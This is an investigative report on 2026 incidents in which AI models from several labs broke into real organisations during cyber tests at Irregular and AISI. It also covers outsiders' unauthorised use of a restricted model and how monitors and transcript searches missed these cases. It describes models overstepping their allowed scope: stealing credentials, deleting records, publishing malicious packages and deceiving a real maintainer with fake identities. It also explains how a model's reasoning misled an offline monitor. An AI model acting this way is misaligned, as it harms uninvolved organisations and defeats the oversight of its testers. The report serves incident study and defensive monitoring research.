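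Alerts were the last protection that could have worked, but the group reportedly used the model for two weeks without interruption. It hid by making harmless requests, which works only against monitoring of what people ask. Monitoring who was asking would have had a better chance of catching the group. Anthropic had allowed only a short list of organisations to use Mythos, so requests from any other account should have stood out on 7 April, whether they concerned websites or software vulnerabilities. If the account belonged to an approved evaluator, the signs would have been subtler, such as building websites day after day. Anthropic may have noticed and been quietly investigating before Bloomberg's report appeared, but its statement mentions only the report.

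### What happened afterwards

Anthropic does not appear to have published a finding on the cause, on how long the access lasted or on what it changed. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but he was repeating Bloomberg's report and had not checked this independently. When Anthropic filed to go public in October, it warned investors that hackers could obtain information about its models and that insiders with access could be a threat, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The article does not mention the Mythos case, but it covers only part of the 335-page filing.

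In June, Anthropic gave another 150 organisations in 15 countries access to the model, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The White House had reportedly opposed a proposal to expand access, according to the letter from Latta's office. Lindner had argued in April that thousands of people at the original partner companies probably had access and that each addition made a leak more likely. If each organisation had a 1% risk of a leak per year, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of at least one leak in a year under the chain formula would be 39.5% for 50 organisations and 86.6% for 200.

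Anthropic had a reason to accept some of that risk. Mozilla's work with Mythos had led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, and the organisations that joined in June include power and healthcare companies, which have a lot to lose from an attack. The April case is also a poor argument against partners in particular, because the organisation involved was probably a contractor and not a Glasswing partner. Anthropic said the access had reportedly occurred in a vendor environment, and CBS News reported that Anthropic uses a small number of vendors to develop its models. A shorter list of partners would therefore probably not have kept the group out.

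More is public about an intrusion that Anthropic did confirm. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that in October 2026 a start-up called Cathedral took less than 12 hours to get into Anthropic's internal network, through a programme that invites outsiders to look for weaknesses. Cathedral reached some sales, personnel and IT systems, and the exposed material included internal messages, meeting transcripts, salaries and job offers. Anthropic said that Cathedral had not reached source code or customers' conversations with Claude. According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic said the model weights were also untouched.

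Outside security researchers attributed this intrusion to poor basic security around third-party software that Anthropic used. Suppliers therefore seem to have played a part in both cases. Cathedral saw a good deal of confidential business information but reportedly never reached the models, while the Discord group reportedly used a restricted model without entering Anthropic's own systems. Separating office systems from models limits the damage from an intrusion like Cathedral's, but it doesn't prevent a contractor's login from giving access to a model it shouldn't.

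Anthropic's account of the October case also covers detection and remedy, which its April statement did not. Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of Cathedral's activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it closed the access the same day. That is much faster than the two weeks in April, but the comparison makes the monitoring look somewhat better than it was. Anthropic claimed to have caught only some of the activity, and Cathedral was going to report its findings anyway, while the Discord group had strong reasons not to.

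## Tests that reached real organisations through an evaluator's environment

Between January and July 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests that should have stayed inside simulated networks. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and Irregular built all the tests. In late July, models also acted against real people and organisations during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given them internet access. Nobody gained unauthorised access to a model in any of these cases.

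### One assumption behind several precautions

Anthropic's prompt ruled out internet access, but Irregular's network had it. This mismatch caused so much trouble because other choices in the test were safe only if the network was closed.

Anthropic set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. That matters little in a closed network, where everything the model can reach is part of the exercise. The reduced safeguards were also safe only in a properly contained environment, as Anthropic later acknowledged.

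Irregular had given a fictional company a name that matched a real internet domain. It normally checks invented names against existing companies and websites, but it missed this little-known domain. The match would have been harmless on a closed network, but on an open one, a model that could not get into the simulated company could find a real one with the same name.

Neither company properly checked for internet access before the runs or watched the logs live. Had they watched the logs, they would have had time to step in. In its September reassessment, Anthropic estimated that each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions but released harmful software there only after nearly 1,400.

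In a test that is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a sign of a fault. Software could have detected such a connection without telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one, which is hard, as Irregular argues.

Several precautions therefore failed together, which makes this a common-cause failure. The false statement in the prompt also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

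The published accounts do not make clear why the connection was open. Anthropic describes both a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and a "misconfiguration" that neither had noticed. A misunderstanding could mean that Irregular wanted the machines to have internet access and Anthropic did not know. A misconfiguration suggests that nobody wanted it. Irregular calls the access unintentional, but adds that controlled internet access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. The cause matters for prevention because comparing the two companies' plans would reveal a misunderstanding, but only testing the network would reveal a wrong setting.

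### What Anthropic's models did

Anthropic disclosed three incidents, involving six runs, on 30 July. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January, which its search of past runs had missed. The table combines the two accounts.

| Model | Runs | What led the model outside | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Took login details and bulk user data from the company; deleted records |
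| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The scenario gave the model a reason to use a public software registry | Malicious software ran on 15 outside systems; the model entered a security company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | The machine it was attacking shut down during the run | Scanned about 9,000 targets; broke into one company and downloaded files |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The model cut off its own target and could not abandon the task | Took login details, changed system settings and read one person's personal information |

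In July, Anthropic assessed the Opus 4.7 case as the most serious in its effects. The model wrote in its reasoning in all four runs that the company was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

Anthropic believes all 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's software belonged to security companies, which install new software in isolated environments to inspect it. This limited the harm, but one company's scanner leaked login details that gave the model access to a live database. The registry removed the software in less than an hour.

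The research model and Opus 4.6 both started looking elsewhere after losing access to the machines they were meant to attack. The environment automatically shut down the research model's target after 24 hours, while the run continued. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's testing software stopped the command from working. Both Irregular's environment and Anthropic's software therefore had faults.

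### What OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. OpenAI (2026) made its case public on 4 August. The case closely resembled the Opus 4.7 one: the instructions ruled out internet access, the fictional target shared its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website through a basic weakness. The model also found and used login details for the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data, but its audit was still under way.

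A Meta spokesperson confirmed a similar breach on 5 August, according to a CNN report that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. Meta, too, blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular said that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". Irregular was right that the models had not forced their way out of a sandbox, which is a sealed environment for running software, but its claim that the action was not sophisticated is more debatable. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* contrasts the statement with Anthropic's account that Mythos 5 went to "extensive lengths".

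Irregular declined to tell The Record whether the fault had affected other clients, but it had affected at least one, Google. On 18 September, Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, during the same Irregular tests. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini guessed a password at a company with the same name as the fictional target. It got into the other two with login details it found in public online repositories while searching for that name. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the model had stopped in all three cases and Google had made sure the companies knew. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Gemini retrieved no information.

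*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google had until then been one of the few AI laboratories that had not disclosed a security lapse. Google had known about the incident since late July. In *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*, the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 reports that Google told The Guardian it saw no need for a public statement because the companies had suffered no damage. Antena 3 also links Irregular to OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That breach arose in an internal OpenAI test, in which the models did break out of a closed environment.

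Irregular wrote in its post of 14 August that it had timed the post to follow public comments "from all relevant customers". Google had not commented publicly, so Irregular either did not count Google as relevant or did not expect it to comment.

### One cause and several incidents

In its post, Irregular describes all the disclosures that followed Anthropic's as part of "the same underlying issue", which arose in a single test scenario, and concludes that they are "not materially separate incidents". In September, Irregular applied the same description to the Google cases.

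The claim about a single scenario is plausible for OpenAI's case and one of Google's. Both involve a fictional company with a real company's name, and Irregular wrote that models from several customers had targeted the same domain. Opus 4.7 also found user accounts on the real company's system that Anthropic suspects other AI runs had left, although these may have been other runs of Claude. Google's two remaining break-ins could also have come from this scenario, since they began with searches for the company's name.

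The incidents Anthropic disclosed did not share a single cause. Each of the three July incidents arose in a different scenario, and the January incident arose in another challenge. The name match had nothing to do with the incidents involving Mythos 5's software and the research model's missing target. The route to the internet also varied. Opus 4.7 used a machine with a direct connection, while the research model got out through the machines it was attacking. Irregular's post concentrates on the name match and leaves the other cases largely unexplained.

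The cases share a common cause, unintended internet access, which is more general than any single test scenario. Choosing another name for the fictional company would probably have spared the real company that several models attacked, but it would not have protected the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered. Blocking internet access would have protected both companies.

Incidents that share a cause are still separate incidents, as Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. One faulty batch of brakes, for example, can cause many crashes. The manufacturer can work out what to repair from the fault alone, but has to look at each crash to learn who was hurt and how dangerous the fault was.

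Irregular has published no count, but the disclosures add up to nine cases, counting an organisation once for each developer whose models broke into it. Four cases involved Anthropic's models, three involved Google's, and OpenAI's and Meta's were involved in one each. If all the cases involving a matching name concern the same company, and Meta's case is one of them, about six organisations were broken into. Each had to find out what a model had taken or changed.

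Irregular said that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. A single round of pre-release testing involves thousands of simulations, so the chance of an incident in each round can still be substantial. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a round of 5,000 simulations would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

Some of Woodward's criticism of the post is too harsh. He sees a contradiction between Irregular's claim about a single scenario and its statement that internet access is connected with many incidents at several organisations, but that statement can refer to incidents elsewhere, including AISI's. He also argues that Irregular gives three incompatible reasons for the name match: a human oversight, the obscurity of the domain, and the chance that someone registers a matching domain after the test is designed. The first two are compatible, since a careless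 check is most likely to miss an obscure domain. The third would matter if the real domain were newer than the test, but Irregular does not say whether it was. The omission is important because repeating the name check before each run, as Irregular proposes, would help mainly with new domains.

The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) calls the shared evaluator a "single point of failure", a description that fits even better now that Google has become the fourth laboratory. The incidents illustrate the trade-off in the earlier calculation about shared suppliers. Because four developers used the same evaluator, Irregular's mistakes could affect all of them, but Irregular could also warn its other customers within days when Anthropic found the problem.

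### AISI's tests with deliberate internet access

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute intentionally gave the models open internet access so that they could download tools and work in conditions similar to a human attacker's. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The models acted as agents, using software tools over many steps without a person directing each one.

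The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, it found 19 actions that went beyond the test, against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

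These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would do this if tested alone, because the runs affected one another. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and left accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. AISI had isolated the agents from its other systems, but they could still reach what other agents had left on the public internet.

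In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI investigated and found no resulting real-world harm, although it acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect. It also says that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people's vigilance rather than any technical barrier.

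According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt identified the simulated networks that the models could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it did not explain what the models were allowed to do on the open internet. AISI had meant the edge of the simulated network to be the limit, but it had also given the agents a legitimate reason to cross it, which was to fetch tools.

Mistakes in the prompt made the task harder. In some runs, an agent had reason to think that no solution existed within the intended limits. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because in some other runs the agent went outside those limits even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

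The institute discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all runs and isolated the relevant machines. In Irregular's environment, the earliest known break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, from January until August.

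AISI responded to the activity better than it detected it. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring caught the activity three days after it began, because the agent had used an unusual kind of connection. An agent that used only ordinary websites might not have set off the alert.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet, and had identified its three incidents by the next day. AISI's test with Mythos 5 started on 25 July. Neither organisation's account mentions a warning from Anthropic to AISI before then. A warning could have led AISI to reconsider a risk that it admits it had accepted for earlier models and not revisited quickly enough, though it might have made little difference, since AISI already knew that its machines were online.

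### Who controlled what

The table sets out who made the main decisions in Anthropic's tests with Irregular and in AISI's tests.

| Task | Claude in Irregular's environment | AISI's July tests |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the prompt | Anthropic | AISI |
| Designing the scenario and running the network | Irregular | AISI |
| Allowing internet access | Nobody, if it was a wrong setting | AISI, deliberately |
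| Switching off safeguards | Anthropic | AISI, with the developers' trust |
| Checking what the model could reach | Both could have; neither did so adequately | AISI, which knew the internet was open |
| Watching the runs live | Both could have; neither did | AISI, through general monitoring only |

Irregular is mostly responsible for the open network and the company's name, because it built the environment. Anthropic is responsible for describing that network without checking it, for setting no limits on the search, and for the faulty command that kept Opus 4.6 from giving up. Both could have checked the connection or read the logs, and each may have left this to the other, as expected from the earlier argument about free riding.

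The developers have described their share of the responsibility differently. OpenAI and Meta pointed to Irregular's misconfiguration. Anthropic described a mutual misunderstanding and wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's attitude is more useful for a developer, because a break-in cannot be undone and the developer can test an evaluator's network before handing over a model.

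AISI's case suggests that dividing the work between two organisations was only part of the problem. The institute wrote the prompt and ran the network itself, but its instructions still did not fully match what it wanted the models to do.

Legal responsibility is less clear. The affected organisations had not agreed to take part in any test. In early August, The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action against them, and whether law enforcement had been in touch. None of them answered. Google said in September that it had notified authorities, which are not named in the Business Times report.

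### An operational failure or an alignment failure

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and task, and an alignment failure is one in which the model itself behaves in ways its developer does not want. Anthropic argued that its prompt had misled the models, so they could reasonably mistake real systems for simulated ones. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos took a similar view. He had called the Hugging Face breach more of a containment story than an attacker story, and in McKerchar (2026) he drew the same lessons from Anthropic's cases.

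The argument for this view is strong. None of the break-ins would have happened if the network had been closed, and Anthropic still believed this in September. The models also worked only on the task they were given. Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals, coordinated with one another or tried to hide their actions.

But the false statement about the internet cannot explain the Opus 4.7 case, because that model had worked out that its target was real. Anthropic later replayed parts of the record with small changes and measured what the model did next. With no changes, Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's system in about 69% of replays. With added evidence that the business was real, it did so in 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the figure to 23%, and those interactions were mostly to read pages or data. An explicit prohibition from the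 operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have assumed that it had permission because it could reach the system and the name matched. When Anthropic's staff asked who had given that permission, the model admitted every time that it had none.

Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic no longer takes those statements at face value. When Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident separately to other copies of the model, they judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that possibility, but not noticeably less likely to continue. Only an unambiguous statement that it was real stopped the model from publishing the software by the original route. Anthropic describes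 the model's failure to recognise real evidence as biased reasoning, and its willingness to continue despite the hints as recklessness.

The research model's record also looks worse than it did in July, when Anthropic was somewhat reassured that the model, then its most recent, had stopped once it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It might still have stopped later in the other cases, but the original outcome was partly luck.

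All these experiments have limits. The replays begin in the middle of a run that has already gone wrong, and Anthropic used other AI models to grade most of the results. Asking a model why it did something does not reliably reveal the reason. Still, the conclusion is more credible than the July one, because several methods support it and it is unfavourable to Anthropic.

AISI's tests make it harder to blame the Irregular incidents on one misleading sentence about internet access. The institute's account mentions no such sentence, yet the same model took harmful actions in AISI's tests too, including deceiving a real person. The evidence is not conclusive, because AISI cannot yet say how far the agent thought it was in a fictional scenario.

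The comparison with AISI also casts doubt on a simple fix that Anthropic proposed in July. Anthropic thought Claude would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. AISI's prompt did list them, though it left out the rules for using the internet. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder that only the named systems were in scope made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it came right before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. An instruction at the start of a run may well have little effect after a thousand actions.

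"Closer to an operational failure" therefore fairly describes why the models could reach real organisations, but it does little to explain why they attacked them. The harm required both the operational failure and the models' behaviour, so The Next Web goes too far when it writes that the story "was never about the models". A test environment has to contain the model even if the model misreads its situation, because evaluators run tests to find out how an unfamiliar model behaves.

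### Evidence from the organisations involved

Nearly everything known about these incidents comes from the organisations involved. Their admissions may be incomplete, but they are believable because no organisation had much to gain from inventing a break-in. Not all the accounts are independent. Anthropic found its incidents in its own records before it contacted Irregular, but OpenAI based part of its description on Irregular's investigation and got its information about the AISI tests from AISI. OpenAI's agreement with those two organisations therefore adds little evidence.

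Statements about harm and about a model's motives are weaker evidence. Anthropic's July report mentioned that Opus 4.7 had taken login details and reached a database, but not that it had deleted records. Anthropic also changed its view of what its models believed within about six weeks, after closer study, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about itself. Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned and says that the break-ins did no harm, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*. Google may be right, and Gemini's stopping in all three cases is better than what Opus 4.7 did. But nobody has publicly identified the three companies, so outsiders cannot ask them whether they agree.

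The reports cannot show how common such incidents are either. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions, and Google disclosed its cases only after a newspaper found out about them. An incident stays out of the public record if neither the victim nor the tester notices it, or if the tester decides not to publish it.

How much an outsider can check depends on what the organisation discloses. AISI named the models and gave the number of runs and actions and the time it took to respond. Irregular wrote of "a handful of cases", and Woodward complained that nothing in its post was "falsifiable by an outside reader". The post states that the affected third parties were notified, though not when or by whom, whereas The Record reported that Irregular had not said whether it had notified them.

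Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 run, so other researchers can check its interpretation of the model's reasoning. It has also given METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. AISI plans to have METR review its own case too. Such reviews can correct a developer's account of what its model did. To establish what happened inside the organisations the models entered, METR would also need logs from those organisations, which had no part in setting up the tests.

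## What reviews of test records found and missed

Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching the records of finished tests. No alarm had gone off during the tests. The search found three incidents within two days but missed a fourth. Bad runs are so rare that even a good detector or a large sample can easily miss them.

### The July search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into Hugging Face. The incident prompted Anthropic to search its own cybersecurity tests, starting on Thursday 23 July, for runs in which Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts the same day and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on Monday and published its account on 30 July.

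The search covered the 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs, or about 1 in 23,500, included a break-in. Four of the six were repeated runs of one evaluation and affected the same company, so the six break-ins are not independent events.

The July post said that Anthropic had "reviewed" these runs, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* repeated the word. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on an agentic search, in which AI agents look through the material and decide what to examine. It chose this method because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. "Reviewed" therefore does not mean that a person read every run. That would take about 23,500 hours, or almost 12 working years, at ten minutes a run, and ten minutes is very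 little for a run that can last 2,000 actions.

The figure of 1 in 23,500 is a poor guide to how often a model attacks a real system when it can reach one, because many of the 141,006 runs may have had no open connection or may have ended before the model looked for one. AISI deliberately gave its models internet access, and in those tests Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, a figure repeated in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about 4,900 times the rate in the July search. The two sets of tests differed in other ways, but much of the gap probably arises because the July rate counts all runs, whether or not the connection was open. A fair comparison would need the number of Anthropic's runs in which it was open.

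### The transcripts that the search missed

In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a set that the July search had missed. The models in these runs also had internet access. When Anthropic scanned the set, it found the fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside organisation's machine in January. Anthropic disclosed the case on 9 September.

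The headline of SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* credits a wider scan with the discovery, but the article correctly describes the batch that Anthropic found while preparing material for METR, before the wider scan. The outside review therefore produced a result before METR reported anything, because Anthropic had to organize its records for METR.

The July search missed the incident because it left out a set of records. Anthropic found the incident once it scanned that set, which it said "turned out to have" internet access. This wording suggests that nobody had realised this in July. A mistaken belief about which test machines were online had caused the incidents, and a search limited to the runs that the company believes were online can miss the very runs where that belief is wrong.

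The January run took place in the same evaluation environment as the other three incidents, but in a different challenge. Anthropic did not name the partner that built it, but SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* identifies it as Irregular. Opus 4.6 left the environment by the same route that the internal research model used in April or later, so the route was still open at least two months after the January break-in. If someone had read the January record promptly, Anthropic and Irregular could have closed that route before the research model used it, and might have found the other openings.

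The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the evaluation supply chain, and the shared route supports that view.

### A scan of 481 million transcripts

After finding the January case, Anthropic extended its search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team (the staff who test models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and records from training. Anthropic first searched them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public network addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude then reviewed these, about 65 times as many as the July search covered.

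The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding the known cases was a useful test of the scan, but Anthropic knew what they looked like when it designed the scan, so the result is weaker evidence about incidents of a different kind. It also does not rule out milder ones. In August, Anthropic had reported that a scan of its recent internal evaluations found models exploiting various misconfigurations in its own sandboxes, although none of this compromised an outside system.

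### Six runs among 141,006

Suppose that a share π of all runs are bad, and that a detector flags a share s of the bad runs and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones. The chance that a flagged run is really bad is then

sπ / (sπ + f(1 − π))

With six bad runs in 141,006, a detector that catches 99% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones would raise about 1,416 alarms. Only about one in 238 would be real. Catching every bad run would barely change this. For half the alarms to be real, the share of good runs wrongly flagged would have to fall from 1% to about 1 in 23,500.

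If the same detector were used on AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5, about 96% of its alarms would be real. Detection is difficult in the larger set because bad runs are so rare there.

If a second detector with the same error rates checked the 1,416 flagged runs, and its mistakes were independent of the first one's, about 20 runs would remain flagged, nearly six of them bad. People could read 20 runs carefully, but they would struggle with 1,416 and might stop taking the alarms seriously. Anthropic found a similar problem in its training environments, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives and left flawed environments in use too long.

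Reading only a sample takes less work but is unlikely to find such rare events. Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts after the tests. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of the six. An even chance would have required a sample of about 11%, and a 95% chance about 39%, or 55,000 runs.

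A sample is much more likely to reveal the open connection that made the break-ins possible. If, hypothetically, 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, a 1% sample would include ten of them on average and almost certainly at least one. But a transcript shows the connection only if the model tried to use it, so network logs or a direct test of the network would be more reliable.

The same arithmetic applies when a search finds nothing. METR (2026) wrote in late August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. If break-ins happen once in 23,500 runs, an evaluator that checks 5,000 runs without error still has an 81% chance of finding none. A small evaluator may therefore find no break-ins only because it has run few tests.

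### Telling forbidden attacks from permitted ones

The incidents were hard to find because they were rare and, according to Irregular, usually came hundreds of turns into a run. Most existing monitoring tools also flag attacks that the test permits, so monitoring has to account for how each test is designed.

Anthropic's experiments show how hard this is. The company ran several of its monitors over the records of the three July incidents, using the most aggressive of the four Opus 4.7 runs. The monitors included the cyber classifiers from its public models and auto mode, a safeguard in its programming tool Claude Code that checks each action before it happens. They also included an offline monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, looking for sabotage and unusual recklessness.

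| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% of actions blocked | 7% of actions blocked |
| Offline monitor | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% of actions flagged during the attack | Flagged, probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

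The classifiers would be useless for finding a bad run among permitted attacks, even though they look best in the table. They flagged many turns from before the models had reached the internet, and the instructions alone triggered them because they describe an attack. In a cyber test, the classifiers would stop almost every run, good or bad. That suits a public product, where a single flag can end the session, but it means f is close to 100% in the formula above.

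The offline monitor missed the case that worried Anthropic most. It classed the activity as allowed because Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the share of actions flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%. Without the reasoning, though, the monitor would probably have missed the research model's run, where the actions alone did not make the harm obvious. Checking each transcript once with the reasoning and once without it would have caught all three cases.

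The weakness may also affect the scan of 481 million transcripts, because Claude read transcripts in the scan's second stage. If Claude saw the models' reasoning, a model that wrongly described its surroundings could have misled Claude too, though it did recognise the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors, which block attempts to leave a test environment, reliably catch the known incidents. It built the monitors after those incidents, so the known cases are an easy test.

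Irregular's point about timing fits the Opus 4.7 case well. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 of its 2,074 actions attacking the permitted target before it found the real company, so a reviewer who stopped after 85% of the transcript would have seen nothing wrong. The point fits Mythos 5 less well, because that model was online almost from the start of its 1,881 actions. An alarm for any outside connection would have gone off early, but AISI could not have used one because it allowed its models to go online.

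### How long the cases went unnoticed

Several organisations gave only the month of an incident, so some of the delays below are approximate. In every case but the last, a model acted outside a test. In the last, people accessed a model without permission.

| Case | Began | Discovered | Delay | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in Irregular's environment | January | August | About seven months | Assembling records for METR |
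| Earliest of Anthropic's three July cases | April | 24 July | Three to four months | A search prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
| Gemini in Irregular's tests | May | Late July | Two to three months | Probably Irregular's warning to its customers |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | 25 July or soon after | 28 July | Up to three days | Security monitoring of outgoing data |
| Outsiders using Mythos Preview | 7 April | By 21 April | Up to two weeks | A press report, as far as is publicly known |

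Detection delays in Irregular's environment depended mostly on when somebody looked. Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI's announcement and needed about two days to find incidents that had gone unnoticed for months. If the announcement had come in May, Anthropic might have found the April incident two months sooner. AISI's delay was much shorter because its general security monitoring was running during the test.

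PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed, reacted faster than any of the testers, and its automatic security systems removed Mythos 5's malicious package in less than an hour. PyPI had an easier task because it never permits malicious software, so it did not have to work out whether an attack was part of an exercise. But the removal did not lead anyone back to the test, and Anthropic learned of the incident only from its own search in July.

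The two affected organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing, so testers cannot rely on outside complaints to learn that a model has got out. Undiscovered incidents may have lasted longer than any in the table.

### METR's outside review

The agreement with Anthropic gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the known incidents, which should let METR check whether Anthropic missed any others. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* says the initial eight weeks can be extended if both agree. Counted from the announcement on 9 September, those eight weeks ended on 4 November, and METR does not appear to have published its findings by then.

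Two other METR publications on Anthropic are easy to confuse with this investigation, but neither independently confirms that Anthropic's list of four incidents is complete. In their October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal Risk Report and called their work relatively lightweight. METR's report of 5 November followed an 11-week investigation of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the November report is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents.

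METR thinks a proper investigation needs more than transcripts. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the models' reasoning developed, and whether the models deceived people or worked together. Investigators should then try to trace the behaviour back to training. For this, METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models and analyse training data.

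Anthropic's own findings support the request. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with certain exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and one without. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now considers that choice a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse, although it found no single root cause. An outsider with only the transcript of the PyPI run could not have discovered this.

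### What the records leave uncertain

A transcript is good evidence of the commands a model sent and the replies it received, but weaker evidence of what those commands did to someone else's system. Anthropic corrected two such details the day after it published its September account. The malicious package had been on PyPI for less than an hour, not about 90 minutes, and the research model had got into only one neighbouring system, not several. In the Opus 4.7 case, the model said under questioning that one of its commands had "likely" deleted a real user's record. The company's own database would be better evidence of whether it did.

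The testers' own evidence may also be split between them. If the developer holds the transcripts and the evaluator holds the network logs, someone who sees only one set of records can miss an incident or misjudge its effects. Irregular wants developers and evaluators to agree in advance on how to share transcripts after an incident. This would help if the contract also gave each side a right to the other's records.

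Sharing transcripts creates a risk because they can contain stolen passwords and personal data. Any organisation that receives them becomes a possible target for attackers. Attackers have already targeted METR twice. In March 2026, they stole one of its keys for public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an access point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information.

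Records can also be false. METR investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident too, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were "spoofed". If so, reviewers need a way to check transcripts against records the model could not alter, such as network logs kept outside the test environment.

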